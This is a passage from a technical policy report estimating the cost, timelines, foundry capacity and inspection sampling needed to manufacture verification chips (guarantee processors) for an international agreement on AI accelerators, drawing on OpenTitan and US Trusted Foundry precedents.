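Tiny Tapeout's TT08 run had 135 projects and its TT09 run had nearly 370, according to Tom's Hardware's *Efabless shuts down, fate of Tiny Tapeout chip production projects unclear*. Tiny Tapeout transferred most of the digital designs to an IHP shuttle. Because German public money paid for that shuttle, customers could only borrow the chips, for up to two years and within the European Union and Switzerland. Other customers could resubmit their designs to a new SkyWater shuttle in September 2025, with chips due in February 2026. Many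 customers had to wait about an extra year.

The SkyWater service has since resumed under ChipFoundry, a company started by two former Efabless managers. ChipFoundry (2025) says it bought Efabless's patents and technology. Tiny Tapeout (2026) submitted another set of designs to the service in May 2026. But according to Tiny Tapeout, ChipFoundry runs a shuttle only if customers fill at least half the places, and it confirms the run just two months before the final submission deadline.

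SkyWater stayed in business, so the weak point was the company between the customers and the foundry. A government could avoid that risk by contracting with a foundry directly, or reduce it by booking places with two operators. The designs that Tiny Tapeout moved to IHP were digital, written as descriptions of logic that software can lay out again for another process. A guarantee processor with custom analog sensors would be harder to move.

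### When a full mask set becomes cheaper

If a mask set costs M, a shuttle chip costs s and a chip from a full run costs f, then N chips cost sN from shuttles and M + fN from the customer's own masks. The two are equal at:

**N\* = M / (s − f)**

For 180 nm, the mask set costs about $300,000 and wafer.space charges $8 per die. It also sells complete 200 mm wafers for $2,000. Each holds about 1,460 dies of 20 mm², so a die costs $1.37. The break-even volume is 300,000 / (8 − 1.37), or about 45,000 chips. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives lower prices of $105,000 for the masks and $790 for a wafer, which would reduce the break-even volume to about 14,000 chips.

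A customer who bought 45,000 dies from wafer.space would need 45 places of 20 mm² each, or about 900 mm² in total, which is slightly more than the largest area a mask can print. So at the higher mask price, the break-even point is roughly where one design would fill the whole shuttle.

For 28 nm, scaling the CMC Microsystems price to 25 mm² gives about $302,000 for 100 dies, or $3,020 each. A full mask set costs $1.2 million, according to a CERN engineer cited in slides from PSI, a Swiss research institute. A wafer costs about $3,000, according to rumored prices in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*, so each die from a full run costs $1.12, excluding masks, testing and packaging. A full run therefore becomes cheaper than a shared one at 1,200,000 / (3,020 − 1.12), or about 400 chips. With a $2 million mask set, the threshold would be about 660.

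This calculation assumes that the customer buys a new place for every 100 dies. An operator might instead agree to print extra wafers from the same masks. At 60 copies per wafer, each extra die would cost about $50, and buying its own masks would become cheaper for the customer only at about 18,000 chips. With the $7,600 wafer price that Khazraee and colleagues give, the break-even would be about 7,000 chips. The 28 nm break-even therefore depends mainly on whether the operator will print wafers for a single customer.

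### A laboratory test

A laboratory test might need 100 chips. At 180 nm, $8,000 would buy 1,000, and wafer.space would mount them on small circuit boards for another $1,500. The extra chips would be useful because inspectors destroy some chips when they take them apart. If two rival states split the 1,000 equally, each could dissect 200 and still have 300 to run. At 28 nm, 100 reference chips would cost about $300,000, a small sum for a government but enough to discourage a university laboratory from trying several designs.

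Both states would have to be allowed to receive the chips, which rules out some shuttles. NW-AI Hub (2026), part of an American government program, describes a 28 nm shuttle that accepts only US organizations and forbids them to send the chips abroad. wafer.space ships worldwide, though export controls could still apply to some designs or buyers.

Delivery would take about half a year. The first wafer.space campaign closed at the end of November 2025. The wafers spent 12 weeks at GlobalFoundries, and customers were receiving chips by late May 2026, as Ansell (2026) reported in *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived*.

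### A pilot with 10,000 accelerators

A pilot with one module per accelerator and 5% spares would need 10,500 working chips, or about 12,350 dies at 85% yield. The next table compares ways to obtain them, excluding design, packaging and testing.

| Method | Total | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nm, 13 places with wafer.space | $104,000 | $10 |
| 180 nm, own mask set and 9 wafers | $318,000 | $32 |
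| 28 nm, 124 places at 100 dies each | $37 million | $3,700 |
| 28 nm, one place and about 200 extra wafers | $0.9 million | $90 |
| 28 nm, own mask set and 5 wafers | $1.2 million | $120 |

Only the repeated purchases at 28 nm exceed the 1% limit of about $400 per B300. Extra shuttle wafers look slightly cheaper than a mask set, but they would cost about $1.9 million at the higher wafer price and leave the customer without masks that could print millions more chips.

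Multi-layer masks put three or four layers of the pattern on one plate. Tekmos' *Explaining NRE*, a chip supplier's guide, says they can cut mask costs by up to 75% but double the cost of wafers. If a foundry offered that saving at 28 nm, the pilot's masks and wafers would cost about $330,000, or $33 per accelerator.

Design costs much more than masks for a pilot. The one-off costs calculated earlier, $2,000 per module for a run of 10,000, would be hard to justify unless most of the design work is also used for the production chip.

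### The reference volume

At 16 million modules a year, the limit on shared runs depends on the node. At 180 nm, wafer.space's price of $8 would still be affordable, even for the H20, but the company could not supply enough chips. It closed its first two campaigns seven months apart, which suggests about two runs a year. If each run had 40 places, as Efabless's did, and verification modules took all of them, the yearly output would be 80,000 dies, or 0.5% of the 16 million. Efabless planned to use shared masks for orders of up to 100,000 parts and dedicated masks for orders of a million or more.

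At 28 nm, buying places 100 dies at a time costs more than seven times the $400 limit per die. Extra wafers at $50 per die would bring the price under the limit but waste most of the silicon. The factory would have to process about 310,000 wafers a year, compared with about 7,000 if the guarantee processor filled every wafer.

The schedule is a smaller problem. A chip made on a shuttle spends about 12 weeks in the factory, and a full run also takes months. Shuttles add a wait for the next one to start, which matters most when engineers have to correct a mistake and try again.

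### What a pilot proves about the production chip

A pilot would test much that does not depend on the masks, including how long a module takes to fit, how often it fails or flags a routine repair as tampering, and whether it slows down the accelerators. Inspectors could also practice checking the signed records. The pilot could use 180 nm chips for most of this even if the production chips were 28 nm, provided that both ran the same software.

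The pilot would provide much weaker evidence that the production chips are free of back doors. New masks give a saboteur another opportunity to change the design, so inspectors would have to examine the production chips from scratch. A change of node also means a new layout, with its own timing faults and weaknesses to electrical interference. Engineers would have to repeat the tests of yield and working life.

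Using the same masks for the pilot and for production would close part of this gap. The US government's Trusted Access Program Office once worked this way. Its *Dedicated Production Runs* says that a client had to test its prototype successfully before ordering production chips, which the foundry then made with the prototype's masks. Rival states could do the same if they kept the masks under joint guard between the two runs. They would still have to watch the factory, because someone could swap a mask or alter a processing step.

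A shuttle makes this arrangement difficult because its masks also carry designs from other customers, who may not want foreign inspectors to examine them. If the chip includes licensed blocks, the foundry may add them after the customer submits its layout, as TSMC does on Europractice's shuttles, so inspectors would also need to check the merged layout. For a 28 nm pilot, the states could avoid sharing masks by buying their own set for $1.2 million, which they could keep using for production if the chip worked. If the pilot revealed a fault, they would have to replace some or all of the masks and test the corrected chip.

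## One large order from an existing foundry

The simplest way to make millions of guarantee processors is to order them from a commercial foundry. The states would agree on one open design, pay for one mask set and buy as many wafers as they needed. At 16 million chips a year, each chip would cost about $4.55 including design, and a year's wafers would equal about five days of a typical large factory's output. But a new security chip takes years to develop, and states that distrust the foundry would need a way to check the chips it delivers.

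### The OpenTitan precedent

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, a small chip that checks a computer's software as it starts and stores its secret keys. Google had used off-the-shelf chips for this since 2009. By 2014 it had concluded that it could get more assurance only by investing in its own chips, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). Google launched OpenTitan in 2018 with partners including lowRISC, the nonprofit that maintains the design. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton produces the chip.

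OpenTitan lists these milestones for the first chip:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Public announcement |
| June 2023 | Engineers freeze the description of the chip's logic |
| November 2023 | Tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the factory |
| February 2024 | Validated chips |
| February 2025 | Production begins |
| March 2026 | Chips ship in Chromebook laptops |

The OpenTitan chip took four years to reach tape-out and another 28 months to reach customers. Some of those 28 months may reflect Google's product schedule, since Nuvoton was due to offer larger volumes from spring 2025. If a guarantee processor taped out in January 2027 and then took as long as OpenTitan did, it would reach data centers around May 2029. It might reach them in mid-2028 if states installed the chips as soon as the factory could supply them in volume.

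By the 2023 freeze of the OpenTitan design, more than 165 contributors had written over 1.5 million lines of code, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan's RTL freeze*. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports more than 275 contributors and over 40,000 tests run on the design every night. Google expected to start using the chip in its data centers later in 2026, which would put an open security chip in the same buildings as the accelerators that an agreement would cover.

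OpenTitan also provides a check on the size of the reference chip. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) laid out a complete system containing OpenTitan in 7.28 mm² on GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process. Even with OpenTitan's permanent memory cut to 64 KB, the memory controller took up about 35% of OpenTitan's area. The 25 mm² reference chip therefore has room for an OpenTitan-like core, more memory and some sensors.

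Permanent memory could affect the choice of node. The first OpenTitan chip uses flash memory, which, according to *Baochip-1x*, has not been able to scale below 40 nm. This suggests Nuvoton makes the chip at 40 nm or above. According to its datasheet, the second generation of OpenTitan replaces flash with resistive memory, partly so that manufacturers can use newer processes. A guarantee processor at 28 nm would probably need resistive memory too, or a separate flash chip. Resistive memory could bring back some closed parts, because the datasheet leaves the memory's error correction to the vendor.

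A 40 nm guarantee processor could use flash but would need more silicon. If the same circuits took up twice the area, a wafer would hold about 950 working chips instead of 2,290. At the same wafer price, the silicon in each would cost $4.20 instead of $1.75. Going below 28 nm would not save much money. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports a Google analysis that found the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm.

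### Ordinary security chips

The 16 million chips an agreement would need would be a modest order for the security chip industry. SIM cards, bank cards and passports use several billion chips a year, often at well under a dollar each. Trusted platform modules, which store keys and record what software a PC or server has started, usually sell in bulk for one to a few dollars each. These are all rough trade figures.

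A guarantee processor would probably cost more than a smart-card chip, because smart-card chips measure only a few square millimeters and their makers spread design costs over far more units. The trusted platform module is a closer comparison, and its price is in the same range as the reference chip's estimated manufacturing cost of $3.30.

### Wafers for 16 million chips

With 2,290 working chips per wafer, 16 million chips need about 7,000 wafers (16,000,000 / 2,290 ≈ 6,987). A factory that makes 40,000 wafers a month would produce that many in just over five days.

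GlobalFoundries, a large maker of mature-node chips, shipped the equivalent of 647,000 wafers of 300 mm in the third quarter of 2026, or about 7,000 a day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GlobalFoundries Q3 2026* (2026). GlobalFoundries (2026) announced that its Dresden site alone should be able to make more than a million wafers a year by the end of 2028. The whole order would take up less than 1% of that site's yearly capacity.

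Larger orders would also fit. The table uses the volumes calculated earlier for different designs and retrofit schedules.

| Case | Chips per year | Wafers per year | Output of a 40,000-wafer-a-month factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference volume | 16 million | 7,000 | 5 days |
| Two-year retrofit | 33 million | 14,400 | 11 days |
| One-year retrofit | 50 million | 21,800 | 16 days |
| High case, three chips per module | 85.8 million | 37,500 | 28 days |

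These figures measure capacity, not delivery time. Each wafer spends about three months in the factory, followed by packaging and testing. The foundry also needs free capacity, which is harder to find than it was a year ago. AI servers need many mature-node chips for power management, control and sensing, and demand for these has filled factories that recently had too little work. UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, expected to use more than 90% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese financial news report *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (财联社, 2026). *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) describes chip designers who have orders but cannot get supply.

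A government could probably still find capacity for 7,000 wafers a year, but it would have less influence over how the foundry handles them. At $4,000 per wafer, the order is worth $28 million a year, while GlobalFoundries takes in $1.9 billion a quarter. A foundry would have little commercial reason to let foreign inspectors onto its production line for an order that small, so the states might have to pay extra for access or require it by law.

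### Wafer, packaging and test prices

Foundries rarely publish wafer prices, but their accounts give a rough average. GlobalFoundries' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $2,940 per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, it reported 619,000 wafers and earnings figures that imply revenue of about $1.83 billion, or $2,960 per wafer. These averages cover many processes and include some income from other services, so they are not quotes for 28 nm, but they are close to the rumored 28 nm price of about $3,000.

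Prices rose by an average of 5–15% in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce figures cited by 赵 in *台积电已通知客户，成熟制程2027年1月起涨价*. TSMC has told customers that it will raise mature-node prices in January 2027, probably by less than 10%. TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) also reports the planned increase. Another Taiwanese foundry, PSMC, reportedly plans to charge 40% more. A 40% rise would take a $3,000 wafer to $4,200, so the $4,000 wafer price used earlier for the reference chip is still a sensible planning figure.

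Packaging and testing prices are less certain. AnySilicon's worked example allows $1.55 per chip for probing, sawing, packaging, final test and logistics. But AnySilicon's *28nm Wafer & MPW Cost Explained* says these steps often cost more than the wafer at 28 nm, because chips at that node tend to have many pins and need complex tests. A guarantee processor would have few pins, but its tamper sensors would need extra testing, and somebody would have to load or register its secret key. Packaging firms also raised their prices in 2026. The expensive case below therefore doubles the $1.55 and uses the highest 28 nm wafer price mentioned earlier.

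| | Cheap | Planning figure | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | $3,000 | $4,000 | $7,600 |
| Silicon per working chip | $1.31 | $1.75 | $3.32 |
| Probing, sawing, packaging, test and logistics | $1.55 | $1.55 | $3.10 |
| **Unit cost** | **$2.86** | **$3.30** | **$6.42** |
| 16 million chips | $46 million | $53 million | $103 million |

The choice of foundry has little effect on these totals. In late 2024, Chinese foundries were reportedly quoting up to 40% less than Taiwanese ones for 300 mm wafers, according to TrendForce's *SMIC, Hua Hong Reportedly Pressure Taiwan Foundries with up to 40% Discount* (2024). On a $4,000 wafer, a 40% discount would save 70 cents per chip. States could therefore choose whichever factory they find easiest to trust, even if it charges more.

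### Cost per chip at different volumes

The next table adds the $20 million in one-off costs assumed earlier to the unit cost. That sum is made up of $2 million for a mask set and $18 million for everything else, and each row spreads all of it over a single order.

| Chips ordered | Wafers | Unit cost | Masks, per chip | Other one-off costs, per chip | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | $3.30 | $200 | $1,800 | $2,003 |
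| 100,000 | 44 | $3.30 | $20 | $180 | $203 |
| 1 million | 437 | $3.30 | $2 | $18 | $23.30 |
| 16 million | 7,000 | $3.30 | $0.13 | $1.13 | $4.55 |

Excluding design, masks make up 98% of the cost per chip in an order of 10,000, 38% in an order of a million and 4% in an order of 16 million. If the first version were faulty and needed a complete new mask set, that would add another 13 cents per chip at the reference volume, but the months of delay would be a bigger problem.

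An order of 100,000 chips would meet the limit of about $400 per module for a B300, but not the $100–130 limit for an H20. In orders of a million or more, the guarantee processor is cheap for any accelerator. At 16 million, it costs about 0.01% of the price of a B300. The one-off cost per chip would fall further if the agreement lasted. A one-off cost of $20 million would come to 30 cents per chip over a two-year retrofit that used 66 million chips.

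Huang's experience supports the $20 million assumption. In an online discussion of *Baochip-1x*, Huang said that the masks for a 22 nm chip cost "single digit millions" of dollars and that the total, with design tools and staff, is typically tens of millions. If that total were $50 million, each chip would cost $6.43 at the reference volume.

### What the design work would cost

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that it would take 10–40 person-years to design an open guarantee processor block that manufacturers could build into their own chips. This work is part of a proposed $10–100 million program to develop the complete flexHEG system. The program would also produce a tamper-evident enclosure, which they expect to take 2–10 person-years, and software that describes and checks AI workloads.

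At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, including software licenses and overheads, the block would cost $3–12 million. The table shows what each estimate would add to the cost of a chip. The program includes the block, so adding the rows together would count the block twice.

| | Total | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips | 16 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, 10 person-years | $3 million | $300 | $30 | $3 | $0.19 |
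| Block, 40 person-years | $12 million | $1,200 | $120 | $12 | $0.75 |
| Whole program, low | $10 million | $1,000 | $100 | $10 | $0.63 |
| Whole program, high | $100 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $6.25 |

The upper estimate for the block fits within the $20 million one-off cost. After $12 million for design and $2 million for masks, $6 million would remain for memory and interface licenses, test development, qualification and replacement masks.

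OpenTitan's history suggests that 40 person-years could be too few. If a tenth of its 275 contributors worked full-time for the four years before tape-out, that would be 110 person-years. That fraction is a guess, since contributors to an open-source project range from full-time engineers to people who fix one line. But a new team could start from OpenTitan's finished and tested blocks, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. Even 110 person-years would cost only $33 million, or about $2 per chip at the reference volume.

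Their guarantee processor is also meant to do more than the reference chip. Ideally, it would be fast enough to recompute the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, though they say a slower one could work. A 25 mm² chip at 28 nm would almost certainly be too slow for that, but it could sign measurements and logs, which is all the smallest kind of module has to do.

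Money is therefore a weaker constraint than time. Petrie and Aarne want the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for major data center construction. OpenTitan's timetable suggests that a new chip would be very hard to finish by then. To save time, states could buy the existing OpenTitan chip from Nuvoton and put their own software on it. They would also save the design and mask costs, but they would have had no chance to observe the making of the masks or the chip's early production.

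### How many chips inspectors must examine

Publishing the design lets each state check what the foundry is supposed to make. Petrie and Aarne suggest checking that the foundry followed the design by comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. The number of scans needed depends on how many altered chips the inspectors are willing to miss.

Suppose a fraction p of the chips is altered and inspectors draw n chips at random. Each chip has a probability of 1 − p of being sound, so the probability that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of drawing at least one altered chip, this must be no more than 1%:

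**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)**

With p = 0.1%, n is 4.605 / 0.0010005, or 4,603 chips. For small fractions, a good shortcut is n ≈ 4.6 / p.

| Share altered | Altered chips among 16 million | Chips to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160,000 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 46,050 |

The size of the order hardly affects how many chips inspectors would need to sample, as long as the sample is a small part of the order. They would need about 4,600 chips from an order of one million or 100 million. In a pilot run of 10,000, where 0.1% is only ten chips, they would need about 3,700, more than a third of the run.

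The number of chips inspectors must examine also depends on how a saboteur alters them. One mask prints about 30 copies of the reference chip at a time, so a change to a single copy on the mask would affect about 3% of all chips. Inspectors would need to examine only 136 chips to have a 99% chance of drawing an altered one. The saboteur could alter just 0.1% of chips by processing seven of the 7,000 wafers differently. Inspectors would then be certain to draw altered chips if they took one chip from every wafer, but they would have to track which wafer each chip came from.

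The inspectors must choose the chips themselves, at random, after packaging, and the factory must not know in advance which ones they will take. Chips that pass also need protection on the way to the data center, because someone could swap them.

### Which kinds of cheating a sample would catch

Random sampling works best against chips that falsely certify an operator's compliance. To hide a large training run, a state would need altered chips on thousands of accelerators. Sixteen thousand would be enough, so a 0.1% threshold may be too lax for a whole year's production. But those chips would have to end up in the same place. If all 16,000 were in one data center with 100,000 accelerators, 16% of its modules would be altered, and inspectors could expect to find one by examining 27. A second round of sampling at large data centers would add a lot of assurance for little money.

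Sampling is much weaker against chips that leak secrets, because a spy may need only a few. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one of 16 altered chips among 16 million, inspectors would have to examine a quarter of the order. States would have to limit that danger in other ways, such as by restricting what the module can read and where it can send data.

### What an examination can recognize

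The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize an altered chip whenever they examine one. If they recognize it only with probability q, p in the formula becomes p × q. At q = 50% they must examine about 9,200 chips, and at q = 10% about 46,000. If their method cannot detect the alteration, no sample is large enough.

Infrared imaging is quick and non-destructive, and it can detect some important changes. For example, a saboteur might add hidden memory to store malicious code, and a few extra kilobytes would not change the size of a chip like the Baochip-1x. Huang, who blogs as bunnie, explains in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* that even an entry-level home setup would reveal an additional memory block, because the smallest blocks are huge compared with the resolution of the image. Inspectors can count the blocks and compare the total with the published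 source code. However, infrared light cannot resolve a single memory cell at 22 nm (bunnie, 2026), so smaller changes to the circuit could escape notice.

A laboratory can look much more closely at a few chips. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC examined OpenTitan engineering samples and production chips for Google and lowRISC. Its staff exposed the dies by chemical etching and precision milling. They then tested whether the chips leaked keys through side channels such as power use, fired lasers at them to cause errors, and recorded the faint light that working transistors emit. They were looking for weaknesses in the design, which every copy would share. Inspectors looking for altered copies would have to compare thousands of chips with a reference, so they would need a faster, more automated procedure.

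Neither approach reliably detects the doping changes described earlier. Against a saboteur who can make such changes, q could be close to zero. Examining more chips would then add little, so the states would also have to watch the factory.

Rival states would want to read the chips' source code, so they could not simply rely on existing security certificates. Huang writes in *Baochip-1x* that open chips are harder to certify under standards such as Common Criteria, because evaluators give a lower score when public source code makes a flaw easier to find. The states would have to agree on their own tests.

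### What the inspections would cost

Examining one chip could cost from a few dollars of a technician's time for an infrared image to thousands of dollars for laboratory work. The next table shows the cost of examining 4,603 chips at three assumed prices.

| Assumed cost per examined chip | Total | Per module, 100,000 modules | Per module, 1 million modules | Per module, 16 million modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
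| $100 | $0.46 million | $4.60 | $0.46 | $0.03 |
| $1,000 | $4.6 million | $46 | $4.60 | $0.29 |
| $10,000 | $46 million | $460 | $46 | $2.88 |

The chips that inspectors destroy add only about $15,000. Because the sample stays the same size, inspection is a fixed cost for each year's production. If two states each examined their own sample, that cost would double. At $10,000 per chip inspected, the two inspections would come to $5.75 per module at the reference volume, which is more than the $4.55 chip but a small part of a $400 budget.

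Under a stricter standard, meant to detect tampering even if only 0.01% of chips were altered, one state would have to examine 46,050 chips a year. At $10,000 per examination, this would cost $460 million a year, or about $29 per module. The laboratories might also struggle to examine about 180 chips every working day. It would be more practical to scan many chips with a fast, imperfect method and send only the suspicious ones to a laboratory. The scan would need a low rate of false alarms, since even one per thousand sound chips would produce about 46 a year, and each could lead to a dispute between the states.

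## A production line reserved for the verification chip

States that distrust a foundry's ordinary production could set up a dedicated line, meaning a factory or a closed-off part of one that makes only the guarantee processor. At the reference volume of 16 million modules a year, this would raise the cost of each chip from $4.55 to about $13 if they reserved time in an existing factory, $29 if they converted an older one, and $104 if they built a large new one. Chips from the new factory would cost so much because the order would use only about 1.5% of its capacity. At 100,000 modules a year, all three arrangements would exceed the $400 limit for a B300.

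### How rival states could watch the line

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the main member states, or both should oversee production. They give no costs, so the costs below are based on assumptions.

The factory would lock its machines to the standard design wherever feasible. A representative of the international body would have to authorize each machine before operators could use it to make anything else. This would reduce output by almost nothing on a dedicated line, where operators would rarely need to switch designs, but in a shared factory the representative would have to approve changes all day. The locks would have to cover machine settings as well as masks, since a saboteur could use either to make the doping changes described earlier.

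Someone other than the manufacturer would then test every chip. Factories already test each chip themselves, so the main extra cost is a second final test, which is 40 cents in AnySilicon's example. These tests would catch faulty chips and crude alterations but would probably miss a back door that stays inactive until it receives a secret input.

Chips would go to the test sites at random. Suppose a saboteur controls one of four sites and needs ten altered chips to pass. The chance that all ten go to that site is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to customers at random, which would make it much harder to hide a large training run. If 16,000 of the 16 million chips were altered, a data center with 100,000 accelerators would receive only about 100 of them on average.

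Cameras would record every facility involved, and staff from each major bloc would be present at all times. One observer per bloc could not follow wafers through hundreds of steps in a large factory, so the estimate below assumes that each bloc has ten posts there and four more across the mask shop, the packaging plant and the test sites. Two blocs would therefore have 28 posts. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five employees, for a total of about 140.

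Finally, inspectors would take about one finished device in 1,000 for extensive testing and would image some of those chips in detail. As with the random samples discussed earlier, if 1,000 chips had been altered, inspectors would have a 63% chance of drawing at least one, and if 16,000 had been altered, they would almost certainly draw one. With only 16 altered chips, which could be enough for a spy, the chance falls to 1.6%.

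| Measure | Assumption | Cost per year | Per module, 16 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on machines | 500 machines at $100,000 each, spread over ten years | $5 million | $0.31 |
| Independent testing | One extra test by each of two blocs | $12.8 million | $0.80 |
| Random assignment and sealed shipping | A second round of logistics at $0.20 per chip | $3.2 million | $0.20 |
| Observers | 140 people at $200,000 each | $28 million | $1.75 |
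| Cameras and access controls | Based on US spending, described below | $10 million | $0.63 |
| Sample of 1 in 1,000 | 16,000 chips at $1,000 each | $16 million | $1.00 |
| **Total** | | **$75 million** | **$4.69** |

Oversight would therefore cost about as much as the chip. The cost of the sample is the least certain, because at $10,000 per sampled chip it would come to $10 per module. The locks, observers and cameras cost $43 million a year regardless of how many chips the line makes. At 100,000 modules a year, they would add $430 to the cost of each module.

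Aarne and Petrie argue that these layers are largely independent. An attacker would have to compromise several machines unnoticed, then the random assignment, then a test site, and still avoid detection in the final sample. They expect even an imperfect version to make the factory harder to attack than other parts of the system. The argument is weaker for changes made before production starts. If someone altered the mask data and inspectors used the same data as their reference, every chip would match the reference. The proposal includes publishing the oversight procedures and rewarding groups, including intelligence agencies, for breaking them in authorized tests, so that such gaps are found.

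### The NSA's own factory

Rival states have never shared a chip factory in this way, but the United States has tried several ways to secure its own supply. The most ambitious was a plant that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, built at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland.

According to the Department of Defense OIG's audit *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995), the NSA wanted its own plant because capable commercial firms were unwilling to meet its security requirements and delivery schedules. Construction and equipment cost about $125 million. The auditors found that the NSA underused the plant because managers had not considered making unclassified chips there too.

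A few years later, the agency was advertising for outside customers. Rhea reported in *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab* that the plant typically started 1,000 wafers a month, each about 150 mm across, and produced 450,000 dies a year, with about 150 designs in production at once. A year's output had the same area as 3,000 wafers of 300 mm, less than half the area needed for the reference volume.

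The NSA planned to close the plant in 2006 and buy from a commercial supplier because moving to the next generation of chips would have cost an estimated $1.7 billion, according to *Defense Microelectronics* (2005), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. A line for guarantee processors might avoid such an upgrade, since a chip that only signs measurements and logs could stay at 28 nm for many years. An upgrade would be more likely if the chip had to keep up with faster accelerators or network links.

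### Other small government lines

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs electronics for US nuclear weapons, kept a production line as a backup to two commercial makers of radiation-hardened chips. Replacing its equipment would have cost $250 million, compared with $40 million at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which made only experimental devices. GAO attributes Sandia's higher cost to the requirement that it stay able to produce chips. Yet Sandia officials said the Department of Defense had not asked them to make any in recent years. A Navy line in San Diego, also kept as a backup, closed in 2004 after it lost funding from the Trident missile program.

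The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency that replaces discontinued chips, chose the cheaper approach of taking over processes that commercial firms were abandoning and running them in a small plant whose equipment would have cost $12 million to replace. The Defense Logistics Agency's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) includes a plan to extend this plant from 180 nm to 90 nm with used machines, for about $80 million over five years. Spread over 160 million modules, that would be 50 cents each. However, the plant was meant for small quantities, and the reference chip's circuits would take up roughly ten times as much area at 90 nm as at 28 nm.

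### The Trusted Foundry contract

In 2004 the Department of Defense and the NSA began buying chips from IBM's commercial factories under special security arrangements, a program called Trusted Foundry. It is the closest precedent for reserving part of a shared factory. The contract had ten one-year options and was "take or pay", meaning the government owed money whether or not it ordered chips.

The program delivered more than 150 new chip designs and over 10,000 production wafers in fiscal year 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2008). Most were probably 200 mm wafers, and 10,000 of those have the same area as about 4,400 wafers of 300 mm. The department budgeted $31.2 million for the program that year, according to its *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006), and its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005) shows that the NSA was due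 to contribute the same amount. The combined $62 million comes to about $6,200 per wafer, including the prototypes and security.

Security was a small part of the budget. The department's share for 2007 was $41.3 million, of which $24.3 million was for chips, $10 million for licensed designs and processes, $5.7 million for security upgrades and $1.3 million for certifying other suppliers. At today's prices, the security upgrades would cost roughly $9 million a year, which is the basis for the $10 million in the oversight table. For 2009, when the budget had a different structure, the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) lists $26 million for chip purchases, $6.9 million for improving suppliers' security and $4.4 million for accreditation.

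Spending has since grown considerably. GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's factories in 2015, won a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, the third of its kind, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. Munoz's *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal* reports that only $17.3 million of this was due up front. IBM kept a separate role in security. Washington Technology's *IBM awarded $576M DOD chip manufacturing contract* (2024) describes a ten-year contract for a trusted enclave, with work at four sites in the United States and Canada. The contract covers surveillance protection, secure infrastructure, program management and engineering, according to GovCon Wire's *DMEA Eyes Trusted Foundry Access III Security Task Order Award to IBM* (2023).

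That contract averages $57.6 million a year, which would be $3.60 per module at the reference volume. The $75 million in the oversight table is therefore plausible for a program of this kind, though IBM's contract serves only one government and covers many chip designs.

### What happened when the factory changed hands

IBM was the Pentagon's only trusted source of advanced chips, so the sale to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company, caused alarm. Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, told Congress that there were no near-term alternatives. The Pentagon had accredited 63 other suppliers, 15 of which could make chips, but contractors had hardly used them, mainly because these suppliers lacked IBM's technology. A defense official estimated that losing access would cost more than $1 billion, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to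 Microelectronics* (2015).

The government also had little commercial influence. The contract brought in less than 2% of GlobalFoundries' revenue, and either side could end it each year, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018). A change of owner would threaten a verification agreement even more, because if a company from one bloc bought the factory, the other bloc might immediately stop trusting its chips. The states would need to sign a long contract with a veto over any sale, or own the line themselves.

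Trusted Foundry also had an easier task than a shared verification line would have, because it had to satisfy only one government, which could choose its own contractors and give their staff security clearances. On a shared line, rival states would have to agree on who may work there. Even with only one government involved, commercial chipmakers find it hard to adopt the US government's Trusted certification because their workforces are international, according to industry observations collected by IDA, an American defense research institute.

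The Pentagon has been relying less on trusted factories. The Department of Defense OIG's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) examined the department's shift to "quantifiable assurance", which relies more on measured evidence about the chips. Rivals would need that kind of evidence because neither would accept the other's clearances.

### Building a new factory

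ESMC, a joint venture led by TSMC, is building a mature-node factory in Dresden, reportedly for about €10 billion. It is designed to make 40,000 wafers of 300 mm a month, or 480,000 a year. The 7,000 wafers needed for guarantee processors would use 1.5% of that capacity.

Spread over ten years and 16 million modules a year, the construction cost is:

**€10 billion / (10 × 16 million) = €62.50 per module**

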